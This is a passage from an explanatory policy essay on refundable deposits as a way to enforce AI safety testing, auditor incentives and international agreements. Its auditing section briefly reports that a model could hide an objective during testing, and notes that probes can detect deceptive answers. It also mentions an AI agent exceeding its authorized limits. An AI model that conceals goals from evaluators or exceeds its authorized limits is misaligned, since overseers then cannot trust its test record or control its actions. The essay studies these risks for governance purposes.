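|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector observe the result? | Mostly, but not how well the crew planned | Yes | Emissions yes, baseline no | Yes, on the day of the visit | Depends on the obligation |
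| Is there a natural end date? | The end of the lease | The end of the clean-up | The end of each monitoring period | No | Depends: yes for a test, no for published weights |
| Can someone repair the harm? | Partly and slowly | Mostly | Yes, by replacing false credits | Partly | Depends on the harm |
| Can the money cover the worst loss? | Unlikely, since loggers can post little | Coal bonds should; most well bonds cannot | No deposit | Few factories posted anything | No, as with most wells |
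| Can a second team repeat the measurement cheaply? | Yes, for stumps and roads | Yes | Yes for meters, no for the baseline | Yes | Depends: yes for a named test |
| Is there a public body behind the auditor? | A weak one in the Philippines | Yes | A UN board | Yes, with power to close plants | Depends on the country |

Whether a feature carries over to AI usually depends on the obligation, so a law could sensibly require a deposit for some duties and not others.

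### What an auditor can see and measure again

An auditor can tell from the logs whether a developer ran a test, much as a mine inspector can see whether a company regraded a slope. But the auditor cannot confirm that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides such a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

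One paper compared 21 laws, recommendations and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators usually get. Of the seven it examined most closely, California's SB 53 had the widest gap between the claims it covers and what an outsider could check. The ratings are based on evaluators' access in 2024 and 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed since METR began working inside Anthropic.

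Examining a model's internal activity may help auditors detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. If an auditor's error rates were that low, a small deposit would be enough. But the study scored individual answers that researchers had already labeled, while an auditor has to judge a whole model without knowing the truth. Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough for that task. For now, a deposit should depend on whether the developer ran the required tests, not on whether the model has hidden goals.

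Named tests are also fairly cheap to repeat, as they are for factory pollution. A second team can rerun a sample with the same settings if the developer keeps the tested version available. Because models change often, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

### Open-weight models and the missing end date

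A coal company gets the last of its bond back once the plants on the reclaimed land have survived for five or ten years. The rough equivalent for a developer that runs a model on its own servers is withdrawing the model, after which the authority can settle the bond. There is no equivalent once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

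An authority might want to hold the deposit until the danger has passed, but a long wait is expensive for the developer. The figures in the table are based on a $1 billion deposit that earns no interest and a developer whose capital costs 8% a year.

| Years until the refund | Value of the refund on the day of deposit | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $926 million | $74 million |
| 5 | $681 million | $319 million |
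| 10 | $463 million | $537 million |
| 20 | $215 million | $785 million |

A developer deciding whether to break a rule compares what it would gain today with the present value of the refund. A longer wait for the refund therefore makes the deposit more expensive and less of a deterrent. If the refund never comes, the deposit is a $1 billion fee that the developer pays whether or not it complies.

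For open-weight models, most of the deposit should therefore depend on what the developer does before releasing the weights. An auditor would test the model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them, and would have to report before the release. The authority could hold a smaller share, perhaps $200 million for two years, to secure duties the developer can still perform afterward, such as reporting misuse and publishing warnings.

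A developer that gives away its model's weights could post a smaller total deposit than a commercial developer, even though the harm is harder to undo. The deposit only has to exceed what the developer gains by skipping a test, and that gain is probably smaller when the model is free. But the authority would also need the legal power to stop publication, because a later penalty can't undo the release.

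### Repair and the worst loss

When a coal company abandons a mine, the regulator can spend the forfeited bond on restoring the land. If an AI developer missed a safety test, the authority could similarly use part of the developer's deposit to hire evaluators, provided the law also gave it access to the model. It could also pay an outside team to fix a weak security control. But the money could not recover stolen weights or undo deaths from a biological attack.

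No practical deposit could cover the worst loss. A $1 billion deposit would fall short in any incident that exceeded the $1 billion property-damage threshold in the Illinois Act and California's SB 53. It would cover 1% of the $100 billion disaster that Trout and colleagues consider. AI resembles the oil wells whose bonds paid for a small fraction of the clean-up, but the shortfall could be far larger. A deposit therefore wouldn't work as a way to compensate victims of a catastrophe, but it could still enforce a testing rule.

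### The public body behind the auditor

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. An AI auditor has similar support in the European Union, where the Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model. In Illinois, the Attorney General would have to win a civil case to obtain a much smaller fine.

Someone must also supervise the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could adapt more quickly than a government department, but it would not supervise developers.

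### A $1 billion deposit for one developer

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Suppose a developer of that size had to deposit $1 billion before releasing a major new model. No known law requires this, and the figures that follow are illustrative.

The deposit would equal less than six days of revenue. If capital costs 8% a year and the deposit earns no interest, it would cost the developer $80 million a year, or about 0.1% of revenue. If auditors wrongly refused certificates to 5% of compliant developers, a compliant developer would also lose $50 million on average. Paying 4% interest on the deposit would halve the capital cost without weakening the penalty.

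A company this rich could also pay a $1 billion fine, so the usual worry that a company will be judgment-proof (unable to pay what it owes) matters less here. The European Union could already fine it up to $1.95 billion, or 3% of its revenue. A deposit would mainly make the penalty faster and more certain.

Many smaller companies could not deposit the same sum. A developer just above the Illinois audit threshold, with $500 million in revenue, would have to deposit two years' revenue. Scaling the deposit to revenue would reduce it to about $7.7 million, too little to deter the company from skipping $20 million of tests. The required tests may cost about the same whatever the company's revenue, so the deposit needs a minimum based on their cost. With an accurate auditor, the formula in the first section gives a minimum of $25 million.

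### When the deposit becomes a price

The largest gain from breaking a testing rule may come from releasing a model early. If the new model would raise the developer's revenue by 15%, and half of the increase would be profit, each month gained would be worth about $400 million. The next table applies the formula from the first section, using the same two auditors. The better auditor's errors reduce the deposit's effect by 20%, and the worse one's by 80%.

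| Months gained by skipping tests | Extra profit | Deposit needed with the better auditor | Deposit needed with the worse auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
| 2 | $800 million | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 3 | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
| 6 | $2.4 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |

With the better auditor, a $1 billion deposit deters violations that gain the developer less than two months. If skipping the tests would gain three months, the developer earns $1.2 billion and expects to lose about $800 million more than if it had complied. It expects to come out $400 million ahead, so the deposit becomes a price for breaking the rule instead of a deterrent. With the worse auditor, the deposit deters only violations that gain less than about two weeks.

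Even these figures may be too low, because an early release can win customers who stay for years. If a three-month lead were worth $10 billion, the deposit would have to be $12.5 billion, and tying up that capital would cost $1 billion a year.

A developer that expects to release many more models has other reasons to comply, such as keeping the regulator's trust. Those reasons disappear if it expects the next model to decide the race or is about to run out of money. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) uses game theory to study this kind of last round. When a game has a known end, players have nothing to lose by cheating in the final round, and cooperation can then unravel back to the start. A refundable deposit gives them something to lose. In the paper's basic example, the amount at stake must at least equal what a player would gain by cheating in the last round,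 no matter how patient the players are or how long the game lasts.

A law can require a larger deposit, but it can also stop the developer from forfeiting the deposit as a substitute for testing. The developer should still have to run the missing tests after a forfeiture, and to restore the deposit before its next release. The authority could take more money for each day the model stays on the market untested. It also needs the power to order the model's withdrawal, because the developer's gain keeps growing after the deposit has run out.

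Liability can also help. In *Resourced Authority*, a company loses its cap on liability once its AI agent leaves its authorized limits. A developer that skipped its tests could lose a similar cap, so giving up the deposit would not settle its other debts.

### Terms for a workable scheme

An independent bank would hold the money, as Boyd recommends. Salizzoni and colleagues find that it is cheapest to collect a deposit as late as the incentives allow, though the risk that a player will withdraw is a reason to collect it earlier. Collecting it three months before release would be a reasonable compromise. The bank would then return the money in stages.

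| Time after release | Release condition | Amount returned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The developer finished the required tests before release and applied the safeguards that the results called for | $500 million |
| 6 months | Security controls stopped a fixed list of attacks, and the developer repaired any new weakness by the deadline | $200 million |
| 12 months | The developer reported the incidents in its records and gave the auditor the access it needed | $300 million |

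This schedule would cost the developer about $62 million in capital, compared with $100 million if the authority kept the whole sum for all 15 months. The tests come first so that the full $1 billion is still at stake when the auditor checks them. The amounts determine when the money is returned and do not limit the penalty for breaching each duty. If they did, a developer could skip its tests and lose only half of the deposit.

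Forfeiture should depend on how much the violation was worth to the developer. A late document might cost $100,000, while releasing an untested model might cost $20 million a day until the developer finishes the tests. After allowing for the better auditor's errors, the expected penalty would be $16 million a day, more than the roughly $13 million the developer gains. The deposit would last 50 days. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for each violation would be too little to deter this developer unless it committed many violations.

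If a developer had to post a separate deposit for every model and released four major models a year on this schedule, it would have an average of $3.1 billion tied up, at a cost of $248 million a year. Requiring a single balance for the whole company, which must be $1 billion on the day of each major release, would be cheaper. The developer would also have to wait for the auditor's first report before releasing another major model, or post a second deposit, because otherwise the same money would have to deter violations on both models.

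The law must also decide when a changed model needs a new certificate. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes canceling an AI agent's certificate whenever its weights change, reducing the certificate's value over time, and adding random audits. The design is untested and comes from an independent researcher. Canceling a certificate after every change would be impractical for a developer that retrains its model each week, so it would be better to require a new one only when further training or gains in ability pass a set limit. Random audits are more useful because the developer could not prepare for them.

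Developers also need a way to appeal. A second auditor could repeat the disputed checks, and a tribunal could decide the case while the bank held the deposit. Suppose that appeals correct 80% of wrongful refusals but also let 10% of detected violators escape. A compliant developer's expected loss from mistakes would fall from $50 million to $10 million. But a violator's chance of recovering its deposit would rise from 15% to 23.5%, so the deposit would have to be about 6% larger to deter violations equally well. The authority should also be able to reopen certificates it suspects are false, since developers will never appeal against those.

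The authority would assign and pay auditors and recheck their work, much as the Gujarat researchers did. It would select them at random from a list of licensed auditors, pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and appoint them for two or three years. Even with only a handful of qualified auditors, random selection would prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

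### Making auditors put money at risk

Auditors could also lose money for approving unsafe developers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies must hire one. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe development. Investing costs it 1 unit of profit and raises its chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60%. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how safely to behave.

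The government might pay the regulator a bounty of 1.2 units only when it catches an unsafe company. But good regulators deter unsafe behavior, which leaves them with nobody to catch and no bounty. A regulator that invests ends up with −1 units, compared with 0 for one that does nothing, so regulators stop investing and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behavior. A regulator that invests and deters its clients keeps the payment and earns 0.2. One that does not invest loses the payment and earns 0. More generally, the payment g must satisfy

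g > (extra cost of investing) ÷ (1 − p²),

where p is the chance that a regulator that has not invested catches an unsafe company. With p at zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If p were 50%, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because a careless regulator would more often keep its money by luck.

The researchers also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers. Bounties produced almost no investment. Vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest where companies would otherwise have taken risks that were bad for society. Some regulators became complacent, however, after companies started behaving safely. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred all the unsafe companies in these cases. Bova and colleagues still preferred the private market because it held back fewer companies whose risks were worth taking. This advantage matters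 less for catastrophic risks, and they agree that overregulation stops being an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough.

The model assumes that the government can find out when a private regulator has missed something, so the researchers say the government must monitor AI companies itself. They describe private and public regulation as complements. The money at risk in their model is a government payment rather than the auditor's own deposit.

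An auditor might be unable to post a deposit large enough to deter it from issuing a false certificate. In the earlier example, an auditor could earn an extra $8 million by being lenient enough to keep a client. If a second team had a 20% chance of discovering a false certificate, the auditor would need to stand to lose $40 million to be deterred. An evaluator with a few dozen employees could hardly post that much. Assigning auditors at random would remove most of the incentive to be lenient, at far less cost.

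A penalty for missed violations could also make auditors too cautious. Suppose the penalty cut the share of violators who get certificates from 15% to 5%, but raised the share of compliant developers who are refused from 5% to 15%. The two changes cancel out in the formula, so the developer's deposit would deter no more than before, but a compliant developer's expected loss from its $1 billion deposit would rise by $100 million. Auditors should therefore lose part of their fee for either kind of mistake, as the least accurate auditors in Gujarat did.

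### Deposits between states

A national scheme depends on a government that can keep the money, but states have no such authority above them. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a deposit scheme for this situation. Each state pays a deposit to a neutral institution. If they all pay, each gets its deposit back when it makes its promised contribution. If any state refuses to pay, the institution returns the deposits and there is no agreement.

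The working paper *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007) shows how large the deposit must be. Suppose three states each promise to spend $10 billion on AI safety research, and each dollar any of them spends is worth 50 cents to every one of the three. If all three keep their promise, each receives $15 billion in benefits and ends up $5 billion better off. If one state breaks its promise while the other two keep theirs, it receives $10 billion in benefits and spends nothing. It gains $5 billion more than it would by keeping its promise, so a deposit of slightly more than $5 billion makes keeping the promise the better choice.

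Each state would need about $15 billion at first to cover the spending and the deposit. A state with only $12 billion could promise at most $8 billion. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large commitment into steps so that states can reuse the deposit after each step. For climate treaties, *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012) proposes that countries deposit a significant sum at ratification and keep adding to it.

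Laboratory experiments give some support to using deposits to enforce agreements. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) found that deposits achieved nearly the best possible result when an agreement required everyone to join, but worked much less well, and sometimes did harm, when it required only some to join. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that even deposits too small to deter cheating helped people coordinate, including when the benefits were uncertain.

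The design of the agreement seems to matter a good deal. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested pledges, fines for missing them and peer evaluation, separately and together, and found that the agreements failed. The fines were not refundable deposits, so the experiment does not contradict Cherry and McEvoy, but it gives reason not to assume that every financial penalty will work. Unlike governments, laboratory participants play for small sums and face no military or electoral pressures.

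Requiring everyone to join may be easier for AI than for climate change, since only a few states host frontier developers. But this requirement gives each of those states a veto, and a developer might move to a state outside the agreement.

Compliance with AI obligations would be harder to observe. Gerber and Wichardt assume that the institution can monitor contributions, and they put the burden of proof on the state that wants its money back. A state could prove that it had spent $10 billion on research, but it would struggle to prove that it had not secretly trained a dangerous model. Salizzoni and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every player sees what all the others do, and they leave uncertain monitoring to future work.

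If all the other players stop cooperating after one cheats, the cheater is punished but everyone loses the benefits of cooperation. For AI, this could mean that one state's violation leads the rest to abandon their own safety rules. The model allows some players to keep cooperating, but the deposit must then be larger, because the cheater still benefits from their work.

Both designs need a holder that all the states trust. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank, which would only have to keep a forfeited deposit, and this is easier than collecting a fine from a state. But rivals might still doubt that the bank would resist political pressure from its most powerful members. The holder in Salizzoni and colleagues' model must remain solvent and follow a refund rule fixed in advance. They suggest using a smart contract, a program that releases money automatically. It could apply the rule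 impartially, but someone would still have to enter whether each state had complied.
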